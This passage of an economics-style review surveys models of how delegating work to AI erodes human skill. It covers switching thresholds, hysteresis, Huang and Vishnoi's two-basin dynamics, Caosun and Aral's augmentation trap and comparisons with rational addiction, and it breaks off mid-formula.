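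A population of experts takes up AI only if the AI's output is worth more than 1, as with the switching line. Lambiotte finds when a population of AI users returns to unaided work by following a single *holdout*, someone with no skill left who starts working without AI. The holdout improves with time and may win over others, but may also give up. The population returns if the holdout's skill, averaged over the whole attempt, is higher than the value of AI-assisted work.

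When results only slightly influence whom people copy, Lambiotte's threshold is λ/(λ + q), where q is the rate at which holdouts give up. The switching line at zero skill has the same form, λ/(λ + r), because the chance of giving up lowers the expected value of practice's later rewards just as discounting does. Staff turnover has the same effect. If a hospital discounts at 0.10, loses a tenth of its radiologists each year and would go back to the AI whenever one left, its effective rate is 0.20, and the switching line after five years of disuse falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

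In the main case that Lambiotte examines, copying depends more strongly on results and the threshold is 0.32, far below the 0.75 for a patient individual when λ is 0.3. Most holdouts give up before relearning much. Doubling the relearning rate raises the threshold to 0.49. Simulations of 10,000 AI users and 20 holdouts give the same threshold when skill erodes four times as fast.

Faster skill erosion gave the population less time to turn back from AI. Lambiotte raised the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 for a limited period, as a spell of low prices might, and then put it back, with a small share of people switching at random throughout. At his standard rates, the population never stayed with AI after a period of 15 time units and always did after 17 or more, where a unit is the average time between one person's reviews of the choice. Across a sixteenfold increase in the erosion rate, the critical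 period fell from about 37 units to 11. The radiologist's own deadline would have fallen more, by a factor of sixteen, probably because the habit of using AI takes time to spread through a population however quickly people forget.

### The cost of coming back

Returning can also involve a cost unrelated to practice, such as a refresher course or an examination to regain a licence. Let F be this cost, measured in years of full-potential output. It lowers the value of working unaided by F, so the line falls by rF for anyone who faces it.

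Suppose F is half a year's output. After five years away, it lowers the line from 0.90 to 0.85 at a discount rate of 0.10, and from 0.79 to 0.63 at the manager's rate of 0.33. The manager's line falls further because F is due immediately, while the higher rate reduces the value of later benefits. If a radiologist's licence lapses as soon as she stops practising, F creates a ratchet even if she has forgotten nothing. With a skill of 1.00 and a discount rate of 0.33, she would return only if AI quality were below 0.84.

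Lost skill can be expressed in the same units. The term (1 − S)/(r + λ) is the total output she gives up while relearning. With λ = 0.3 and r = 0.1, it is almost exactly one year of full output after five years away and 1.6 years after ten, and it can't exceed 2.5. With both amounts included, the line is 1 minus r times their sum.

A saving in running costs has a different effect. If delegating saves wages worth 0.05 of output every year, the AI quality at which delegating pays falls by 0.05 for experts and novices alike. More people will then delegate, but the gap between the quality at which an expert delegates and the quality at which a deskilled person takes the work back stays the same. An employer who wants to know whether delegation will be hard to undo can look at the costs of returning, since a cheap AI does not by itself make delegation harder to undo.

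### Entry, exit and the strong dollar

Economists had worked out much of this logic by the late 1980s for firms deciding whether to enter or leave a market. They borrowed the word *hysteresis* from physics for an effect that remains after its cause is gone.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays an entry cost to start production and an exit cost to stop, while the price of its product varies randomly. The firm enters only when the price exceeds its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost. It leaves only when the price is below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. At any price in between, the firm neither enters nor leaves, so firms that entered during a temporary boom can remain after the price falls to a level at which they would not have entered.

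Retraining lowers the switching line by this same interest charge, rF. Dixit's firm waits for an even wider margin than the interest requires, because the price may move again and waiting lets the firm decide later. The switching line leaves out this *option value* because it holds A constant. In Dixit's numerical examples, hysteresis was significant even when the costs of entering and leaving were small.

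Dixit set out to explain a common behaviour. Firms don't invest as soon as the price covers their long-run costs, and they stay in business for long periods while making losses, as he noted in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992). A hospital would be doing something similar if it kept using an AI that was somewhat worse than its radiologists could become.

A firm's entry cost is the same whether it has been out of the market for one year or ten, but the radiologist's switching cost grows the longer she delegates. She faces no such cost when she starts delegating, only when she stops. Lambiotte notes that economists usually find switching costs where people have invested in equipment or training, whereas in his model they come from lost skill.

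The older theory comes closer to this problem when it includes learning by doing. Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, modelled two countries that can make the same range of goods. Producers learn only from the output of their own industry at home. The country that makes a good therefore gets better at making it, which locks in the initial pattern of trade.

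Suppose a discovery of oil or gas pushes up one country's wages for some years. Some of its industries move abroad, where foreign producers gain the experience that producers at home are missing. If the boom lasts long enough, those industries stay abroad even after wages come back down.

The rival's progress is enough to cause this, even if nobody forgets anything. An AI that improved while people's skills stayed the same could keep their work in the same way, though modelling that requires letting the AI's quality change over time. In Krugman's model, what one firm learns also spreads to the rest of its industry, so no single firm has reason to accept losses to gain experience that the others will use too. A temporary subsidy can then be enough to win an industry back. The radiologist on the switching line counts the full benefit of her own practice, but a hospital that expects rivals to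 hire her away does not, so subsidising practice there might be worthwhile for similar reasons.

Economists have found it easier to derive hysteresis in models than to find it in data. Between 1981 and 1986 the dollar was on average 31 percent above the level that would have kept America's foreign debts and assets stable, and many people feared lasting damage to American industry. Krugman (1988), in *Long-Run Effects of the Strong Dollar*, examined three ways this could have happened: the interest on new foreign debt, the movement of capital out of industries that compete internationally, and the loss of customers and distribution networks to foreign firms.

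Krugman found little sign of any of them. The extra interest burden came to about a quarter of one percent of national output. He found surprisingly little evidence that capital had moved, and no solid evidence that firms had lost market position in a way that would keep the trade balance down at a given exchange rate. He did think the United States had become less competitive, but he attributed this to slow productivity growth. He was writing soon after the dollar fell, so slower effects might not have appeared yet.

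The ratchet could be just as weak in practice. If radiologists relearn at λ = 1 and discount at 0.10, the middle zone after five years' disuse runs only from 0.96 to 1. The AI would have to end up in that range for radiologists to leave it work that they would have kept for themselves had they still been experts. With slow relearning and a three-year horizon, the range is about five times as wide, so the rates have to be measured to tell whether the problem is serious.

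### What the simple line leaves out

In the model, the AI never fails. Suppose instead that it fails on a fraction p of scans, that the failures are obvious, and that the radiologist then reads those scans with whatever skill she has left. If these few scans are not enough to keep her in practice, delegating is worth (1 − p)A/r + pS/(r + φ). The threshold for taking work back now depends on the forgetting rate φ, because her skill has some value while she delegates and it fades.

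At a failure rate of 2 percent this makes little difference. With φ and r at 0.1 and λ at 0.3, the line after five years away moves from 0.90 to 0.91. At a failure rate of 20 percent it moves to 1.05, so even a deskilled radiologist should take the scans back unless the AI is better than an expert whenever it works.

Treating people as a fallback can also change who ought to practise. On the switching line, the least-skilled people are the last to return. Singh and colleagues study workers who stay below the AI whenever it functions, so their skill matters to a single employer only when the AI fails. That employer keeps the least-skilled workers most involved because they have the most to gain from practice. When workers can move to rival employers, the most skilled can instead be kept most involved.

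The law of learning matters most for people who have lost nearly all their skill. If learning speeds up with skill, as Park and colleagues assume, the line at a skill of 0.61 falls only from 0.90 to 0.88, with λ at 0.3 and r at 0.1. At zero skill, learning that depends wholly on skill never starts, so the line falls from 0.75 to 0. The 0.01 that Park and colleagues add for teaching raises it only to 0.25. Under this law, an institution that waits until nobody can do the work would take it back only if the AI were very bad, if at all. An institution that acts after five years faces much the same choice under either law.

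People who learn from the AI's answers, as in Huang and Vishnoi's extension, keep some skill while delegating but may still not take the work back. If their skill stops falling at 0.30, as in the earlier example with an AI of quality 0.90, the line at that skill level is 0.825. The AI's quality is above that line, so they keep delegating.

Real scans also differ in difficulty. A radiologist who could take back only the scans the AI reads badly might lose little output and still get useful practice, but the all-or-nothing choice rules this out.

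To place the line correctly, she also has to know her own skill and how quickly she would relearn. After five years of delegating, she has no recent results of her own to go by. If she believes λ is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, she will put the line at 0.80 instead of 0.90, and leave her scans with an AI of quality 0.85 when she would have done better to take them back.

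## When reliance follows observed results

The radiologist in the previous model compares two futures and picks the better one. Many people instead try AI on some cases and use it more if it beats their own results. Huang and Vishnoi model people who adjust this way, and find that a small difference at the start can determine whether someone ends with full skill or none.

### The two equations

A person faces a stream of similar cases and leaves a share d of them to the AI. Her skill changes according to

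dS/dt = S(1 − S)[(1 − d)(1 − S) − ΔdS]

and her delegation share according to

dd/dt = κd(1 − d)[(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

The skill equation multiplies the baseline law, in square brackets, by S(1 − S), which slows change when skill is near 0 or 1. Time is measured in units of 1/λ, so the two rates combine into one number, Δ, the forgetting rate divided by the learning rate. With the earlier values, λ = 0.3 and φ = 0.1, Δ is one-third and a unit of time is 3.3 years. Huang and Vishnoi usually set Δ to 2 in their illustrations, which makes the forgetting rate twice the learning rate.

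The reliance equation compares her error, 1 − S, with the AI's error, 1 − A. Squaring the errors makes large ones count for more. If the AI's error is smaller, she delegates more, and κ sets how quickly she responds. The factor d(1 − d) keeps the share she delegates between 0 and 1, but it also means someone who starts at exactly zero never tries the AI.

She delegates more whenever A is above S, so her switching line is the same as that of someone who looks only at today's output. But she adjusts gradually and keeps some cases in the meantime, and practice on those cases may make her better than the AI before she has delegated too much.

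### Why there are two places to end up

Two hypothetical trainees both start with a skill of 0.4 and use an AI of quality 0.5, with Δ at 2 and κ at 3. One delegates 20 percent of her cases and the other 30 percent. If a rule fixes these shares, their skills settle at 0.67 and 0.54, respectively.

If the trainees respond to results instead, both delegate more at first, because the AI is better than they are. The first trainee still practises enough to overtake the AI after about two units of time, or seven years at λ = 0.3. She then takes cases back, which gives her more practice, and she ends with full skill and no delegation. The second trainee's skill reaches only about 0.43 before her growing reliance makes it fall, and she ends with no skill, delegating everything.

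When the share of work delegated to AI is fixed, a drop in skill leaves a person with more to learn and less to forget, so their skill moves back towards its single resting point. If the share instead depends on observed results, a drop in skill also makes the AI look better by comparison, so the person delegates more, which pushes their skill down further.

A diagram of the model is a square, with skill increasing from left to right and delegation from bottom to top. The bottom right corner represents full skill with no delegation, and the top left represents no skill with complete delegation. Delegation rises to the left of a vertical line at S = A and falls to the right of it. Learning and forgetting balance along a curve that slopes down from the top left corner to the bottom right. Skill falls above this curve and rises below it.

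The line and the curve cross at one point, where neither skill nor delegation changes. This point is a *saddle*, meaning that a person exactly there would stay, but a tiny change in skill or delegation could send them towards either of two outcomes. The *basin boundary* rises from the bottom left corner through the saddle to the top right corner. People who start below it end with full skill, and people who start above it end with none.

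Someone who is better than the AI can therefore still become worse than it. Suppose a person with a skill of 0.6 delegates 80 percent of her cases to the same AI of quality 0.5. She starts to take cases back, but when her skill has fallen to 0.5, she still delegates about 79 percent. From then on the AI is better, and she delegates more again.

A quicker response (a higher κ) helps people who start out better than the AI, since they take work back sooner, and harms people who start out worse. Only people's skill relative to the AI's would matter if they responded instantly, and only their initial delegation share would matter if they responded extremely slowly.

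### How much delegation is too much

The saddle lies at S = A and

d = (1 − A) / (1 − A + ΔA)

This *critical share* is the fixed delegation share at which a person's skill would settle at the AI's level. Someone who is now as good as the AI will end up with full skill if she delegates less than this, and with none if she delegates more.

| AI quality (A) | Critical share, Δ = 2 | Critical share, Δ = 1/3 |
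|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 25% |

The share of cases a person can safely delegate falls steeply as the AI improves, because staying level with a better AI takes more practice. It also depends heavily on Δ. With an AI of quality 0.9, a person who forgets twice as fast as she learns can safely delegate one case in twenty, while a person who learns three times as fast as she forgets can delegate one in four.

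For someone whose skill differs from the AI's, the limit on delegation is the height of the basin boundary at her skill. With A at 0.5, Δ at 2 and κ at 3, the limit is about 7 percent at a skill of 0.2 and 62 percent at a skill of 0.8, so beginners can delegate much less than experts before reaching it.

### What Huang and Vishnoi prove

**There is one boundary, and it slopes upwards.** A standard theorem guarantees that a single curve of starting points leads into the saddle. Huang and Vishnoi trace this curve backwards in time. To rule out loops, they multiply both speeds by a positive weight and find that the resulting flow shrinks every patch of the square. A closed loop would have to enclose a patch that didn't shrink, so the curve must run back to two of the corners.

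The upward slope follows from comparing two people. If one has less skill and delegates more than the other, they stay in that order forever under the equations. So if a person is headed for the low-skill corner, so is anyone with less skill and the same delegation share.

**Better AI enlarges the low-skill basin.** In a similar comparison, between two people who are identical except that one has a better AI, the person with the better AI always delegates at least as much and never has more skill. Anyone who would lose their skill with the weaker AI would therefore also lose it with the stronger one. As A approaches 1, the boundary approaches the bottom of the square, so almost any delegation leads to the low-skill corner.

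As the AI improves, ending up without skill also reduces output less. With an AI of quality 0.5, a person who delegates everything loses half of her potential output. At quality 0.99, nearly everyone who delegates ends up without skill, but average output is only 1 percent below potential. A larger low-skill basin is therefore a serious problem mainly where people need their judgment for something else, such as checking the AI or standing in when it fails.

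**Short-run gains turn into losses.** Huang and Vishnoi prove that if a person starts out worse than the AI and delegates some of her cases, then after some finite time she will always do worse than she would have without AI. Without AI, her skill would rise towards 1 and eventually pass A. From then on, the cases she delegates come out worse than if she had never used AI, and so do the cases she keeps, because she has had less practice. This shortfall shrinks towards zero if she is in the high-skill basin but is permanent if she is in the low-skill basin.

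The reversal may take a long time to appear. With λ at 0.3, a trainee who starts at 0.4 and works unaided passes an AI of quality 0.5 after 2.5 years and one of quality 0.9 after 36 years. Under the baseline law, this takes 0.6 and 6.0 years, respectively. These times are upper limits, since the AI user can fall behind earlier, but a short trial could still easily record only the gains.

*The Geometry of Learning under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, describes early decisions as "effectively irreversible", but the loss is of the kind that people could repair through practice and choose not to. In the example with A at 0.5, someone whose skill had dropped to 0.1 would recover if she delegated less than about 2 percent of her cases, but she has no reason to do so while the AI gets better results.

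The loss comes from short-sightedness as much as from the shape of the equations. The reliance rule gives no weight to future results, and on the switching line a patient enough person always takes work back from an AI of quality below 1. The earlier version is therefore only partly right to attribute the loss to stability rather than to incentives, although the model needs no conflict between employer and worker to produce it.

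### When people misjudge the AI

In the reliance equation, people know how good the AI is. Huang and Vishnoi also consider a person who misjudges its quality. She decides how much to delegate based on what she believes, but her results depend on the true quality. If she believes an AI of quality 0.8 has quality 0.9, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.9 and, with Δ at 2, the critical share falls from 11 to 5 percent. Overestimating the AI widens the low-skill basin, and underestimating it widens the high-skill one. If she believes the AI is as good as anyone could ever be, the high-skill basin disappears.

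Experience corrects such mistakes when people find out the right answers. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who received this feedback adjusted their reliance to how reliable the AI was. However, they relied on it heavily from the start rather than building up trust. In one experiment, reliance was 83 percent on the first trial. It fell to roughly chance level only when people had been very confident of their own answer before seeing the AI's and then learned that the AI was consistently unhelpful.

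Such high initial trust would matter a great deal in the model, although following advice in an experiment isn't the same as handing over work. With A at 0.5, Δ at 2 and κ at 3, a person who began by delegating 83 percent of her cases would need a skill of about 0.97 to avoid the low-skill basin.

Feedback is also easier to get in some jobs than in others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that showed people the right answer after every trial. It notes that users of many AI tools can check the output themselves, for example by running the code. But a radiologist may not learn for years that a scan she passed as normal showed a cancer. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work by Lu and Yin in which people who got little feedback used rules of thumb that could make them rely on AI too much or too little.

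In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan study a person who supervises a machine on repeated decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. She finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts. If she doesn't perform the biopsy, she never learns whether the patient had cancer, so she draws no conclusion about the machine from that case. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*.

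Suppose the machine is one of two types, and she doesn't know which. The better type catches 90 percent of the cases that need action and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the others. The worse type's rates are 70 and 30 percent, and hers are 80 and 20. (These figures are invented.) If she always follows the machine, she sees only its hits and its false alarms. Hits raise her opinion of it and false alarms lower it, but the false alarms it avoids and the cases it misses don't affect her opinion.

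Her eventual belief then depends on how common the condition is. If more than about 65 percent of cases need action, she sees mostly hits and becomes convinced that she has the better machine, whichever one she has. If fewer than about 33 percent do, she becomes convinced that she has the worse one. She learns which machine she really has only when the share is between those figures.

A person who also uses her own judgment can still fail to learn. If the condition is rare and the machine is better than she is, she never settles on whether to rely on it and keeps overruling it occasionally. Cancer screening is probably like this, since only a few women in every thousand have a cancer to find. Her hesitation makes her somewhat less accurate but keeps her in practice.

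A person may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is, even though it is worse, when most cases need action. Lending is a likely example. Most applicants would repay, so most of the loans that a mediocre system approves turn out well, and the lender never learns which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

De Véricourt and Gurkan assume the person's accuracy stays fixed. If her skill faded while she deferred to the machine, her mistaken belief that it was better than her could come true. She would end up worse than a machine she could once beat, and a fair test at that point would support her continuing to use it.

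De Véricourt and Gurkan show that either of two changes would prevent these failures. She could find out the right answer in every case, whether or not she acted. Or she could learn from the unverified cases too, by noting how often the machine's answer matched her own. This comparison works only while her own judgment is still reliable enough to be informative, so it is least useful to people who have delegated for a long time.

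### Which results survive other assumptions

The two basins exist only while the AI's quality, A, is below 1, the level of human potential. As A rises to 1, the saddle moves to the bottom right corner and the high-skill basin vanishes. Anyone who delegates at all then ends up without skill, whatever her history. The model doesn't cover an AI of quality 1.10, like the one in the screening example, because the squared term would count its extra quality as an error. A modeller would have to treat its quality as 1. Path dependence could return if the AI later got worse.

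Park and colleagues use a different reliance rule, based on the plain difference between AI quality and skill plus social pressure to delegate, but in their equations too, the high-skill state is stable until AI quality reaches 1. They report that skill collapses suddenly at an AI quality of around 0.85 in simulations of 100 people, where random disturbances push people across the boundary before the high-skill state itself disappears. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of skill decay but does not show that two basins or a threshold exist.

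**The multiplicative law.** The two basins don't depend on the factor S(1 − S), though none of Huang and Vishnoi's variants tests this because they all keep the factor. Removing it from the skill equation leaves the saddle in the same place, and the arguments about loops and about comparing two people still hold. The table shows the highest safe delegation share for A = 0.5 and Δ = 2. The middle column uses a higher κ so that skill and reliance have the same relative speeds at the saddle as in the first column.

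| Starting skill | With S(1 − S), κ = 3 | Baseline law, κ = 12 | Baseline law, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 9% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 59% | 43% |
| 1 | 100% | 71% | 47% |

The factor matters mainly at the extremes. A person at exactly full potential never forgets anything when the factor is included, even if she delegates every case, but without it she can lose her skill by delegating heavily from the start to an AI half as good as she is. The last two columns differ only in how quickly people respond to results, which affects most people more than the factor does.

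If skill fades towards a floor instead of zero, people have more room to delegate. With Δ at 2 and a floor of 0.3, the critical share rises from 33 to 56 percent for an AI of quality 0.5, but only from 5 to 8 percent for one of quality 0.9. A floor also lets people leave the low-skill state if the AI is worse than the floor, because even someone who has delegated for decades can then do better than the AI and starts taking work back. Without a floor, she would go on delegating to an AI of any quality above zero. Huang and Vishnoi find the resting points for the version with a floor, but they prove the shape of the boundary only for the version without one.

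**Squared errors.** Huang and Vishnoi derive learning, forgetting and reliance from powers of the same gaps, and they show that two basins remain when they replace the square with another power. But the critical share depends heavily on the power. For an AI of quality 0.8 with Δ at 2, it is 33 percent with unsquared errors, 11 percent with squared errors and 3 percent with cubed errors. The figures in the earlier table are therefore much less certain than the existence of a critical share.

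Squaring also affects how the model treats an uneven AI, which Huang and Vishnoi prove is equivalent to a steady AI with the same average squared error. An AI that is perfect on nine cases in ten and scores 0.5 on the tenth has an average quality of 0.95, but people in the model respond to it as if it had a steady quality of 0.84. Occasional bad failures therefore help protect people's skill in the model, provided people notice them.

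The remaining variants have weaker support. When people learn from the AI's answers, the equations give the higher resting point described earlier, but the shape of the basins comes from simulation. Huang and Vishnoi also rely on simulations for the variant with random noise in how people judge results and the variant in which people have two skills. With moderate noise, people near the boundary can end up on either side, but the two outcomes remain distinct.

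In another variant, the AI's output depends partly on the user's skill. The saddle remains, but reliance responds less strongly to observed results because a less skilled user also gets less out of the AI. If the output depended entirely on the user's skill, she would never see a difference between the AI's results and her own, and reliance would stop responding to results.

The simulations mostly vary one assumption at a time around the same few settings. They show that two basins can arise in many versions of the model. Data are needed to determine whether real workers have values of Δ and κ that would put them near a boundary.

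## When the decision-maker looks ahead

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, people respond only to results they have already seen. Caosun and Aral instead model a decision-maker who knows exactly how fast skill fades and chooses the amount of AI use that maximizes discounted output. Even with this foresight, she often accepts the loss of skill. Caosun and Aral posted the model in April 2026 and, according to *The Capability Transfer*, have since revised it. The equations and figures below come from the April version.

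### What AI adds alone and through skill

Caosun and Aral let the value of AI depend on who is using it. With full potential at 1, a worker's output is

(1 − d)S + (α + βS − γd)d

The first term is the work she does herself. In the second term, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and β is how much her own skill contributes to the work she does with AI. A tool that writes standard letters has a high α and a low β, while a diagnostic assistant whose suggestions a doctor must weigh has a higher β. The term γd makes each further increase in AI use worth less than the last. If β and γ are both zero, α is AI quality, and the equation gives the output assumed in the switching-line model.

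Skill follows the baseline law with one rate for both learning and forgetting, so dS/dt = λ(1 − d − S). The best level of use is then

d = [α − (1 − β)S − λV′(S)] / 2γ

Here V′(S) is the value, in discounted future output, of having slightly more skill today. The terms α − (1 − β)S give what a little AI use adds to output now, and λV′(S) is the future output she loses by practising less. Someone who cares only about today's output leaves out λV′(S). If the formula gives less than 0, she doesn't use the AI, and if it gives more than 1, she automates the whole job.

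### A loss worth accepting

When β is 1, skill is equally useful with and without AI, and output simplifies to S + αd − γd². An extra unit of skill adds one unit of output now and a shrinking amount later, with a total discounted value of 1/(r + λ). If λ is 0.3 and the discount rate r is 0.1, this value is 2.5. Each unit of AI use therefore lowers the discounted value of output by 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, through lost practice. If α and γ are both 1, the best level of use is (1 − 0.75)/2, or 12.5 percent.

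On the day she adopts the AI, her output jumps from 1.00 to 1.11. Her skill then gradually declines towards 0.875. Output falls below its old level after about seven years and settles at 0.98, a steady-state loss.

Adopting the AI was still rational, because her discounted output is 10.16, compared with 10.00 if she had never used it. Even if she counted every year equally, her cumulative output would stay ahead for nearly 27 years, which is longer than many people have left in their careers. Warning her about skill loss would not change her decision, because she has already taken it into account.

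If the decision-maker dropped the AI, half of her lost skill would return in 2.3 years. But she has no reason to drop it, because starting from a skill of 0.875, continuing to use the AI is worth 9.84 and working unaided 9.69. When β is 1, the best level of use doesn't depend on skill, so this isn't a ratchet. If a change in the work reduced α below 0.75, she would give up the AI immediately, just as an expert would.

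If she forgets at a rate of 0.1 and still learns at 0.3, this AI no longer causes a loss. She uses it for about 31 percent of her work. Her skill again settles near 0.87, but her output settles at 1.08, well above the old level. Only weaker tools, with α between 0.25 and about 0.43, still cause a steady-state loss. When both rates are 0.3, the loss occurs for any α between 0.75 and 1.25.

### Five long-run outcomes

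Caosun and Aral divide AI deployments into five regions, according to how much people use the AI and whether long-run output is higher or lower than it would be without the AI. The table lists their examples and the values of α that lead to each outcome when β is 1, λ is 0.3 and the discount rate is 0.1.

| Outcome | Example | α if γ = 1 | α if γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use | Plumbing, complex negotiations | Below 0.75 | Below 0.75 |
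| Partial use, lower output | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.05 |
| Full automation, lower output | Customer service scripts | Never | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Partial use, higher output | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.25 to 2.75 | Never |
| Full automation, higher output | Data entry, standard letters | Above 2.75 | Above 1.15 |

When γ is small, the benefit of using the AI more diminishes slowly, so people move quickly from a little use to full automation. Partial use then improves long-run output only if β is above 1, which is why Caosun and Aral use the example of experienced doctors, whose judgment makes the AI more useful.

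The range in which long-run output falls is narrower when the decision-maker is more patient. With γ at 1, the range runs from λ/(r + λ) to 1 + r/(r + λ). At a discount rate of 0.33, it runs from 0.48 to 1.52, about twice as wide as at a rate of 0.1. If the decision-maker doesn't discount the future at all, the range disappears.

Caosun and Aral have no direct measure of α, so the examples are illustrations. They did estimate β for several occupations from ratings of how much judgment the work requires. These estimates correctly separated three experiments in which AI helped less skilled workers most from two in which it helped more skilled workers most. That supports the distinction between α and β, but the experiments measured only short-run output, so they can't show whether skill faded.

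A better AI can also reduce long-run output. In the skill-neutral case with γ at 1, raising α from 0.75 to 1.00 lowers long-run output from 1.00 to 0.98, because the worker uses the AI more and practises less. Raising α further increases output again.

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) reaches a similar result by modelling effort. Workers in the model gain skill through effort, and AI reduces the effort they need to make. Suppose an unskilled worker always puts in just enough effort to produce an output of 1. A better AI lets her do this with less effort, so she learns more slowly. Skilled workers produce more with the better AI, but fewer people become skilled.

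A made-up example based on their model shows how large the effect can be. Output is the square root of the sum of skill, AI assistance and effort, and each unit of effort counts as a loss of half a unit of output. Skill is either 0 or 1. Unskilled workers become skilled at a yearly rate of 0.01 plus their effort, and skilled workers lose their skill at a yearly rate of 0.2.

| AI assistance | Share of workers who are skilled | Average output |
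|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 61% | 1.18 |
| 1.0 | 5% | 1.02 |

These workers ignore the future, but Aouad and colleagues also prove that better AI can lower long-run output when workers look ahead, at least in a version of the model with two skill levels where skill fades fast enough. Far-sighted unskilled workers try harder than short-sighted ones, but they also reduce their effort as the AI improves. By their own measure, they still gain from the improvement when it arrives, because they could keep their effort unchanged and produce more.

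### When workers split for good

If β is above 1, skilled workers gain the most from AI and use it most. Using it reduces their skill, which gives them reason to use it less, so workers with the same potential end up equally skilled.

If β is below 1, the least skilled workers use AI most, which sets off the same feedback as in Huang and Vishnoi's model. When this feedback is strong enough, workers on one side of a threshold end up with full skill and no AI use, while those on the other side end up with no skill and complete automation.

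For someone who considers only today's output, the split occurs when

2γ < α < (1 − β)S̄

where S̄ is full potential. The left-hand inequality means that a worker with no skill automates everything, and the right-hand one means that a worker at full potential doesn't use the AI at all. Caosun and Aral's own condition for a far-sighted worker is (1 − β + 2λaS̄)S̄ > 2γ, together with a range for α. The extra quantity a describes how the value of additional skill changes as skill rises.

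Their example sets potential at 5, α at 2.5, β at 0.3, γ at 1, and both λ and the discount rate at 0.1. They report a threshold of 1.67. Workers who start below it lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach their full potential.

However, 1.67 is the threshold for someone who puts no value on future skill. At that level she would use the AI for two-thirds of her work, which is just enough to maintain her skill. Someone with a discount rate of 0.1 would choose differently. If she had no skill, she would get 15 in discounted output from full automation but 25 from learning to work unaided. Full automation is the better of the two only at discount rates above about 0.23. The formula for a doesn't support the example either, because at these values it requires the square root of a negative number.

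Foresight doesn't always prevent a split between people who become experts and people who lose their skill. In the switching-line model, suppose AI quality is 0.85, λ is 0.3 and the discount rate is 0.1. Anyone with a skill above 0.40 should work unaided and will reach full potential, while anyone below that should delegate permanently. If a manager with a discount rate of 0.33 decides instead, the threshold rises to 0.71. A trainee at 0.50 would then delegate and lose her skill, although she would have become an expert if she had made the choice herself.

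Aouad and colleagues find another way for a workforce to separate into skilled and unskilled groups. In their model, skilled workers can tell when an unreliable AI has failed, and put in effort when it has. Unskilled workers can't tell, so they may trust the AI and stop practising. Individual workers' skill still moves up and down at random, so nobody is stuck permanently.

### A manager with a three-year horizon

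Caosun and Aral compare the choices of a worker with a discount rate of 0.10 and her manager, whose rate is 0.33. With α at 0.8, β at 1.3 and λ at 0.3, the worker would use AI for 14 percent of her work, and the manager would have her use it for 26 percent. Her skill settles at about 0.75 under the manager's choice, compared with 0.86 under her own. The manager sees most of the early gain, but much of the loss comes after the manager has left.

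Caosun and Aral define the *augmentation trap* as a situation in which the worker is worse off over her lifetime than if AI had never been adopted. They write this as

V_W(with AI) < V_W(without AI)

Both sides are discounted to the day of adoption at the worker's own rate. They include her output and any other value she places on having the skill.

The manager in this example does not put her in the trap. At her own discount rate, her lifetime output is worth 10.25 if she chooses how much to use the AI, 10.07 if the manager chooses, and 10.00 without AI. She loses most of the gain when the manager chooses, but she is still slightly better off than without AI.

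The skill-neutral case does produce a trap. For a fixed level of use d, AI changes the worker's lifetime output by

d(α − 0.75 − γd)/r

With α and γ at 1 and r at 0.1, the gain from AI is largest at her own choice of 12.5 percent. It shrinks to zero at 25 percent, so she falls into the trap if someone else sets her AI use at more than double her own choice. A manager with a discount rate of 0.33 sets her AI use at 26 percent, which lowers her lifetime output to 9.97. Any manager with a discount rate above 0.30 would leave her worse off than if she had no AI.

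An equally patient employer can also create a trap by ignoring what a worker's skill is worth to her outside the job. If each unit of skill gives her a further benefit worth more than one-sixth of a unit of output a year, the employer's choice of 12.5 percent leaves her worse off overall. That benefit might be the satisfaction of understanding her work or, as in the model by Singh and colleagues, the ability to move to a rival employer.

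A worker who chooses for herself can't fall into the trap. She could decide never to use the AI and be exactly as well off as she would be without it, so if she uses it, she must expect to do at least as well. This argument holds only if she judges her future correctly and is free to choose, and a worker whose promotion depends on this year's output may not have that freedom. Caosun and Aral suggest making managers' pay depend partly on how their staff's skills develop over several years, much as some companies delay giving executives their shares.

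### The comparison with rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) made a similar argument about harmful habits in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*. In their model, consumers foresee what smoking or drinking will do to them. Past consumption builds up a stock that harms them and strengthens their desire for the next cigarette or drink. The stock fades if they stop. If this reinforcement is strong enough, people with the same preferences can end up either abstaining or addicted, depending on the stock they start with. A temporary shock, such as a divorce, can start an addiction that continues after the shock has passed.

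Lost skill plays the same role as this stock. When β is below 1, past AI use makes using it today more worthwhile, because the worker has become worse at doing the job herself. When β is 1, past use is harmful but not addictive, because it lowers her output without increasing her reliance on AI.

Becker and Murphy's theory also suggests a way to tell far-sighted people from those who follow results. A rational smoker who knows that cigarettes will become more expensive next year starts cutting down now. Similarly, a far-sighted worker with β below 1 would practise more as soon as she learned that she would lose access to the AI. A worker in Huang and Vishnoi's model would wait until the results changed.

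In Becker and Murphy's model, having the choice to smoke does not make the addict worse off, because people lose nothing by having an option they don't take. The same is true of the worker's choice to use AI in Caosun and Aral's model.

### When unused AI is harmful

Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, study a junior researcher for whom turning down immediate rewards takes effort. In each period she chooses between a short project that pays 1 immediately if it succeeds and a long project that pays more in the next period. A skilled researcher always succeeds. An unskilled one is less likely to succeed but can become skilled by working without AI. Using AI improves her chances of success, but she learns nothing from it.

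Whenever she passes up an immediate reward, she pays a self-control cost of

c × (best immediate payoff available − immediate payoff chosen)²

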